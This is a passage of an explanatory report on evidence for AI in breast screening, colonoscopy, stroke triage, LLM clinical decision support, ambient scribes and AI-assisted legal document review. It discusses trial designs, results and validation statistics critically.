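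AI can also select people for an extra test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software selected women whose mammograms looked clear but whose risk of cancer seemed high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. That comparison covers only women with high AI scores, and a woman whose score was wrongly low would not have been offered the scan.

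### The MASAI trial, step by step

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

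1. After staff took the mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists knew which group a scan belonged to, but the women did not.
2. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was designed to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
3. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10.
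4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without those marks.
5. The radiologists then cleared the woman, called her back or referred the scan to a consensus meeting. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

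Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan went through ordinary double reading.

The researchers worried that having fewer readers would mean finding fewer cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was 6.1, against 5.1 with ordinary reading. The results by score show why the sorting worked:

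| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

About 85% of the cancers found in the AI group were in the 7% of scans that two people read. The table also shows that leaving scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would save a great deal of work but miss at least the six cancers that a single radiologist found in them.

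In the full trial, AI-supported screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. Ordinary double reading found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The trial did not measure the hours saved. Most of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, so a programme that already uses one reader per scan could not expect a similar reduction.

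There were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the software's extra-high-risk group, despite instructions to call back all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. The low call-back rate alone does not show that the radiologists rejected the right scans, but the nearly unchanged number of false alarms and the later follow-up make the low rate more reassuring.

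The trial tested the score, the marks and the change in staffing together, so its results cannot separate their effects. The researchers showed radiologists the score because they expected it to make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. They acknowledged that people might come to rely too much on the software over time. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI marks have shown that this danger is real.

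### Interval cancers and the unanswered questions

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. They also reveal mistakes that go unnoticed at the time, because women whose mammograms look clear don't have biopsies.

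Better reading can catch only some interval cancers at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed scans from 46 women who later had interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 8 of the cancers, while 19 were not visible even in hindsight. The rest showed only slight signs. An AI system marked the correct place in 16 of the 46 cases.

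*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, published in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that test.

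The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls it a clinically relevant improvement. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or of an aggressive type, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

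Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed in that group by the end of follow-up (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group. Specificity was 98.5% in both.

However, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, even though random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the 65 may be cancers that ordinary screening would have found at a later round, and others may be due to chance. Some may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosis raises measured sensitivity just as useful early detection does, but it exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

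The kinds of cancer found suggest that overdiagnosis was not the main explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding breast tissue, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the low-grade in situ cancers least likely to become dangerous. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reads this pattern as a sign of genuine benefit.

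That reading is reasonable, but MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds would help settle the question. If AI simply found the same cancers sooner, the next round should find fewer of them in the AI group.

It is also unclear how well the result will apply to other programmes. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, puts the average AUC of AI working alone at 0.89, but estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

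A software update may not help with the cancers that people miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. The figure for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%.

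A much larger test began in England in November 2026. The EDITH trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan (Zhang, Xinhua, 2026), and the health service will change its screening procedure only if the AI-assisted method proves as safe and effective as the present one. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

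### Live marks during colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would eventually turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection highlights possible growths on the live video. The doctor can look closer straight away, and a laboratory can examine whatever the doctor removes.

The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez reviews two randomised trials. In the first, by Repici and colleagues, the rate among 685 patients was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In the second, by Wang and colleagues, the rate among 1,058 patients was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

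In Repici's trial, the gain in detection came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with AI and 26.5% without, and adenomas of 6 to 9 mm in 10.6% with AI and 5.8% without. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to become cancer, so a rise of 14 percentage points in detection does not imply an equally large benefit to patients. Neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it. Doctors who use the software may also become worse at finding adenomas without it, as one observational study suggests.

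### Changing who goes first

A tool that reorders a queue of scans can help even if it finds nothing a doctor would have missed. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and specialists can remove the clot in a procedure called thrombectomy. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so software helps if it spots the blockage on a scan and alerts the team immediately.

Sánchez describes a trial of this approach at four specialist stroke centres, all of which eventually adopted the system, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Among 243 treated patients, thrombectomy began about 11 minutes sooner with the system. The trial was too small to establish whether patients recovered better. The system combined automated detection with secure group messaging, so some of the gain may have come from better communication. The result covers only patients who had the procedure, so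 it leaves out anyone whose blockage was found too late to treat.

The main danger of using AI to reorder a queue of scans is that a patient the software wrongly ranks low has to wait before any clinician can notice the mistake. When software marks a mammogram instead, the radiologist is already looking at the scan and can disagree. Reordering the queue is an autonomous use of AI even if a doctor eventually reads every scan, because the ranking delays patients before anyone has checked it.

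A simple calculation shows how the delay grows. Suppose that a radiologist reads 6 scans an hour and that 12 are waiting when a new patient's scan arrives. In order of arrival, the new scan waits 2 hours. Now suppose the software fails to flag it, while other scans that it does flag keep arriving and go to the front. The wait becomes:

Wait in hours = scans already ahead / (scans read per hour − flagged scans arriving per hour)

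With 1.2 flagged scans arriving each hour, the wait is 12 / (6 − 1.2), or 2.5 hours. If the software flags twice as many, the wait rises to 12 / (6 − 2.4), or about 3 hours 20 minutes. False alarms therefore harm patients the software has missed, by making them wait longer.

When AI sets the order in which scans are read, the average wait for urgent patients can fall even if the urgent cases it misses wait longer, because most urgent patients move forward. A hospital should therefore measure the wait for missed urgent cases separately. It can also set a maximum wait for every scan, whatever score the AI gives it, and let the referring doctor move a patient up the list.

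The stroke trial is weak evidence for AI triage in emergency departments, which is a broader task than looking for a blocked artery. Patients arrive with chest pain, broken bones, infections or confusion, and no single test shows afterwards how urgent each case was. Hospital admission is an imperfect measure of urgency because it depends partly on doctors' habits and the number of free beds. A long wait can also make a patient sicker, so the ranking may affect the outcome that researchers use to judge it.

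The harm from a wrongly low score depends on who acts on it. If software advises a triage nurse who has just examined the patient, the nurse can overrule the score before it causes a delay. If the score sets the order of patients directly, the patient depends on someone in the waiting room noticing that they are getting worse. An evaluation of emergency triage software should report which arrangement it tested and what happened to the sickest patients who received low scores.

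### Why narrow tasks have the best evidence

Clinicians use breast screening and colonoscopy to answer a narrow question, whether anything looks suspicious. A biopsy, laboratory report or cancer registry later provides an answer that does not depend on the AI, so researchers can count errors the same way with and without the software. Screening programmes also examine enough people for large trials, and MASAI could randomise women automatically without changing their appointments. The main trial of autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease also addressed a narrow question.

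Sánchez suggests that narrow tasks also suit cooperation between people and software. A mark on an image directs the doctor to one place, and looking there takes little effort, whereas checking a complete diagnosis can take almost as much thought as making one. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the trials did not compare output that is easy to check with output that is hard to check.

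Even a clear reference result shows only what researchers tested for. A laboratory can confirm that a 4 mm growth was an adenoma, but not that removing it prevented a cancer.

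## Using language models in consultations and diagnosis

Unlike a radiologist looking for cancer on a mammogram, a doctor in a general clinic starts with a complaint such as fever or tiredness and has to decide what to ask, which diseases to consider, which tests to order and what to prescribe. Large language models (LLMs) can make suggestions at each of these steps, but for many of the decisions, no later test shows which choice was best.

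### Three working arrangements

The simplest way to use an LLM is to type in a case and ask for possible diagnoses, tests or treatments. The clinician then has to check the facts in the reply as well as its conclusions. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the model wrote that a patient had a fever when the case gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A physician noticed the mistake by comparing the reply with the case. The clinician also has to check doses and guideline recommendations against a source other than the model, and consider what the question left out.

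An LLM can instead review the record while the clinician works and interrupt only when it detects a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, AI Consult, built by Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications and moves on, the software sends the record so far to an LLM. A green tick means the LLM found no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red pop-up stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

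Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for minor gaps in the patient's history, and clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

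A clinician using this kind of tool has to judge whether a red alert fits the patient, who may have told them things that are not in the record. A green tick also needs some caution, because the LLM receives only what the clinician has typed and cannot take account of a symptom that nobody recorded.

In the third arrangement, software called an ambient scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note that the clinician signs. The clinician has to check the draft against what the patient said and the examination findings, and remember anything the draft leaves out.

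### Experiments on written cases

Most experiments with diagnostic LLMs test physicians on written descriptions of patients. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. For each case the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had used the model.

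The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit or a small harm is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs of the cases and with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians in prompting might help. Physicians may also have dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

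Goh's group also studied management, which covers decisions about treatment, further tests and follow-up. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases that revealed new information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The model alone scored 43.7%.

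Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to earn more points, and when the researchers allowed for length, the GPT-4 group's advantage fell to 3.7 points. Graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, so physicians could sometimes score higher by adding suggestions. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little between the groups, with 7.7% of answers receiving severe harm ratings with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), GPT-4 may have helped more with management than with diagnosis because of the task, the information supplied, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. Two trials are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

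Everett and colleagues reused the 2024 diagnostic cases but changed how physicians worked with the model. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list points of agreement and disagreement, and criticise each diagnosis. The 27 physicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own averaged 85%, and the 43 who answered first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources.

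The 75% came from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the model's, because no group worked without AI throughout. Those physicians then had a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores a little even without AI. The AI-first result is more convincing because it compares two groups of physicians whom the researchers assigned at random. The 3-point gap between the two ways of using AI could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model could also make answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores on those two parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

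The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in the AI-second group and 3% of the time in the AI-first group. The researchers had told it to ignore the clinician's answer, but it did not always do so. A physician who hears their own idea repeated may mistake it for independent agreement. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found, in simulations with eight models, that a clinician's reasoning can change the advice for better or worse. A sensible precaution is for clinicians to write down their own diagnosis first and then give the model only the facts of the case, so that neither opinion influences the other.

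### The Kenyan trial

Unlike those experiments, the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) involved treating real patients. It tested AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 Penda clinics. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record system with the tool switched off.

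Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. The main analysis covered 9,347 of them and excluded those the researchers had lost contact with and those who had seen more than one officer. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

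Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the LLM (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio, the trial's main result, was 0.77, which favours the LLM. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

This means the odds were 8% higher with the LLM. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the LLM (an adjusted ratio of 0.77).

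The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which probably explains the reversal. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the LLM and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officer does, the raw rates partly compare clinics. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

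| | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 failed (3.0%) | 20 of 500 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 500 failed (0.6%) | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,500 failed (2.2%) | 28 of 1,500 failed (1.9%) |

The LLM group did better at each clinic but worse overall because two-thirds of its patients went to the clinic where failure was more common. The adjusted ratio is therefore the fairer comparison.

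Neither figure shows a benefit. The raw rates slightly favour care without the LLM, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The raw rates do not show harm either. In the LLM group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, though a trial of this size could not rule out rare harms.

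The notes were better when officers used the LLM. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations without knowing which officers had used it. With the LLM, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% higher for the completeness of the note and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the LLM's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or about 92% altogether. It judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

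Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions departed from it. Even if all the advice that the panel rated neutral or unsafe fell among those 521, at least 439 would still be unjustified departures from sound advice. In these cases, human review did not improve on the software's advice. In trials with deliberately wrong advice, clinicians had the opposite problem and accepted too much of it.

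The officers may sometimes have had good reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who refused a test. The review also covered only cases in which the LLM raised a red alert, so it does not show how many serious errors the LLM missed. Even so, these figures suggest that giving clinicians the right to override software does not ensure that their overrides are sound. Rejecting good advice may also expose them to malpractice claims.

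An earlier study at Penda also found better decisions by clinicians but no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

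Staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote that study, so both organisations had an interest in its result. The later trial was more independent. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis, though two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The two studies also differed in how strongly Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In the earlier study, the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively promoting it. The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which may mean that clinicians learned from the tool. The later trial added no incentives, which may help explain why officers so often did not use sound advice.

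### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Some of the improvement in Kenya may have been only in the notes. Officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have credited them with reasoning that came from the model. Their treatment of patients changed less. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever with the tool and 79% without it. There was no clear difference in malaria prescriptions or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the LLM, but that comparison leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software.

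Real improvements in care could also be hard to detect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Diagnosing a cold more accurately, for example, changes little. Suppose the tool prevented one treatment failure in ten, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. It would need even more because each officer treats many patients. The researchers estimated that a trial designed to detect modest effects on hospitalisation and death would need more than 100,000 patients.

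Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked at the same clinics and could discuss cases, so some of the LLM's advice may have reached patients in the comparison group. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a clinic without such checks. Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. These are reasons to run larger and longer trials, but the result of this one remains inconclusive.

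### What newer models might change

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind today's models. A newer model might catch errors that GPT-4o missed and raise fewer needless alerts. It would also need to be fast, since Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its quick replies and found that advice had to arrive before the clinician moved on. But the panel already judged about 92% of the advice in red alerts to be safe and appropriate, so in those cases a better model would change little unless clinicians acted on its advice.

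The strongest recent result comes from rare diseases, which few doctors see often enough to recognise. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases with internet search alone or with search and a specialised model called RaDaR. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the model. The researchers also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients. For 61% of these patients, it listed the correct disease before any doctor had recorded suspecting it. But all 113 had a confirmed rare disease, and the model could list up to ten possibilities at each visit, so this analysis did not measure how many people without a rare disease would undergo unnecessary tests because of the model's suggestions.

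General models have improved too. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems on difficult published cases and found that GPT-5.6-Sol gave the best second opinions on every measure. Another LLM scored the opinions after the researchers calibrated it against physicians' ratings, and no clinician used the opinions to treat anyone. Some weaknesses may remain. HealthDay (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found current models highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities. That list matters most early on, when a doctor is still deciding what to test for.

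Better models also raise the question of whether a physician's review improves the result. In the Goh and Everett trials, physicians with GPT-4 never scored higher than GPT-4 alone. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon perform five basic cognitive tasks better than physicians who control an AI. The experiments on written cases only partly support that view, because a person had already done much of the diagnostic work by collecting the history, examination findings and test results in each case. A trial would have to include the conversation with the patient to show that an LLM could manage without the physician.

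### Notes that software drafts

The best trial of ambient scribes so far is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), from the University of California, Los Angeles. It randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial covered about 72,000 consultations, according to Medical Economics (2026). Compared with the usual method, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, according to HealthDay. The fall with DAX was small enough to be chance. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either product.

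Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally" in notes from the AI scribes, with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common were missing information and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and there was one mild patient safety event. These ratings are not error rates, because physicians could not report errors they overlooked, such as a missing symptom.

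Some mistakes by AI scribes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. After another patient at the same clinic talked about their cancer history, the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". This error is more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary instruction, and another doctor could act on it. Before signing a note, a clinician should check drug names and doses, who said what, and every item in the plan, preferably while the conversation is still fresh in their memory.

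Few studies check the notes independently. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, mistaken inclusions, hallucinations and bias. They also rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it, which is more useful than only counting errors. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as somebody reviewed every note before submission, but that study also had clinicians audit their own notes. A hospital could estimate the error rate better by having a second person compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients agree.

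Checking AI scribes' drafts more carefully would use up some of the time saved. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions that linked scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is 48 seconds per patient. This saving already accounts for the checking doctors did, but if they only skimmed the drafts, spending one more minute on each note would cancel it out.

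## Running an AI-assisted document review

In a large lawsuit, a lawyer may have to answer for a search through millions of documents, most of which nobody on the team will read, whereas a doctor can check a drafted note against a conversation that ended a few minutes earlier. During discovery, a party has to search its emails, chats and files and hand over those relevant to the other side's request, which US lawyers call "responsive" documents. It can hold back privileged documents, which are mainly confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice.

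Lawyers call the use of software to sort these documents technology-assisted review, or TAR. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) recalls that in 2012, as a federal magistrate judge, he wrote the first judicial opinion approving TAR.

### Three ways to sort the documents

In the oldest method, lawyers mark a sample of documents for relevance, and a classifier learns from that sample and scores the collection. The lawyers then choose the score above which a document counts as relevant. People can read every document above that score, or the lawyers can accept the software's classifications and check a sample.

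In continuous active learning, the software is trained during the review. It shows reviewers the documents it ranks highest, learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. Relevant documents become rarer as the review goes on, and the lawyers stop when finding another one would take more reading than it is worth.

An LLM does not need a training sample. Lawyers write instructions that explain the case and what counts as relevant, much as they would for a team of junior reviewers, and the model applies them to each document. Relativity, a discovery software supplier, sells one such tool, aiR for Review. For each document, the tool gives a recommendation, a reason and citations to the text, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Relativity recommends testing the instructions on samples that people have already reviewed.

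All three methods leave the lawyer with a series of decisions:

| Step | What the lawyer decides |
|---|---|
| Collection | Whose files to search, and whether to narrow them with search terms first |
| Definition | What makes a document relevant |
| Teaching the software | How to mark the training documents, or how to word the LLM's instructions |
| Cut-off | The minimum score, when to stop reading, or which of the LLM's categories count as relevant |
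| Validation | How many documents to sample, and what result would mean more work |
| Privilege | Which relevant documents to hold back |
| Production | Whether the search was reasonable enough to sign for |

Mistakes at the collection stage are easy to overlook because review teams usually measure recall only on the documents that reached the software. If search terms catch 80% of the relevant documents and an LLM finds 85% of those, the whole process finds only 68%.

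Price also affects the choice. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 18 of 23 responses put the price per document clearly lower for generative AI than for on-site lawyers. The sample is small, and Robinson is chief marketing officer of a company that sells such reviews. The prices may also leave out the cost of human quality checks and of handling documents that the software cannot process.

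### How to validate a review

Suppose a party has 100,000 documents, of which 7,300 (7.3%) are relevant. An LLM review with an assumed recall of 85% and a precision of 29% would sort them like this:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,205 | 15,192 | 21,397 |
| Discarded | 1,095 | 77,508 | 78,603 |
| Total | 7,300 | 92,700 | 100,000 |

**Elusion** is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, here 1,095 of 78,603, or 1.4%. The remaining 98.6% is the negative predictive value. Lawyers can estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the discarded documents.

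An elusion of 1.4% sounds almost perfect, but this review missed 15% of the relevant documents. The figure is low mainly because most of the collection was irrelevant to begin with. If only 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing at all has an elusion of just 1%. To judge completeness, lawyers have to convert elusion into recall:

Recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion × documents discarded)

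The parties in James v. Cerebras, a 2026 California case, agreed that elusion should not exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If 3% of the discarded documents in the example were relevant, the review would have missed 2,358 of the 7,300 relevant documents, for a recall of only 68%. In a collection where 2% of the documents are relevant, a party could meet the 3% limit without finding any of them.

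In practice, nobody knows the true number of relevant documents, so lawyers have to estimate recall too. They can draw a random sample from the whole collection and have someone code it without seeing the software's decisions. A sample of 1,000 from this collection would contain about 73 relevant documents, and the recall estimate depends on those 73 alone. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error gives:

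1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 73) = 0.08

True recall could therefore be from about 77% to 93%, so the review may have missed between 500 and 1,700 documents. Halving the margin of error would take a sample of about 4,000.

Parties argue about these choices because they affect the cost and the result. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a 2024 case summarised by the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed over whether to test a search by recall or by elusion. The plaintiffs also wanted 98% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, while the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of 5. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms would require reading about 3,400 documents, and the defendants' terms 385. With an elusion of 1.4%, the smaller sample would contain only about five relevant documents.

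### The Redgrave study

In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a 2026 comparison by Redgrave LLP, the US law firm he helps to lead. The researchers used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal requirements, or about violation or reckless disregard of them, so a mention of opioid sales alone was not enough.

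One review used aiR. In the other, a team of 24 people used Relativity's active learning tool. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output, and marked 73 as relevant. Measured against the expert's decisions, the results were:

| | aiR | Active learning and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 88% (78% to 94%) | 64% (52% to 75%) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
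| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Reviewers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The confidence intervals for recall do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The second column is also a real example of the problem with elusion, because the team missed more than a third of the relevant documents even though elusion was only 3%.

The 98% saving in time would fall to about three-quarters at most if people had to read every document aiR flagged before handing it over. aiR flagged about 22% of the sample, which suggests roughly 10,000 documents in the full set, and most of them were irrelevant. Reading them all would take at least another 250 hours at the human team's pace.

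### What the comparison measured

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two reviews had worked under different rules. With active learning, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was relevant. With aiR, the software's decision was enough. Applying the same rule to both tools removes aiR's advantage:

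| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97% |
| A contract lawyer | 60% | 64% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active learning tool selected 76% of the documents (34,409 of 45,004). Even so, the tool gave the contract lawyers almost all the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the lawyers rejected about a third of them.

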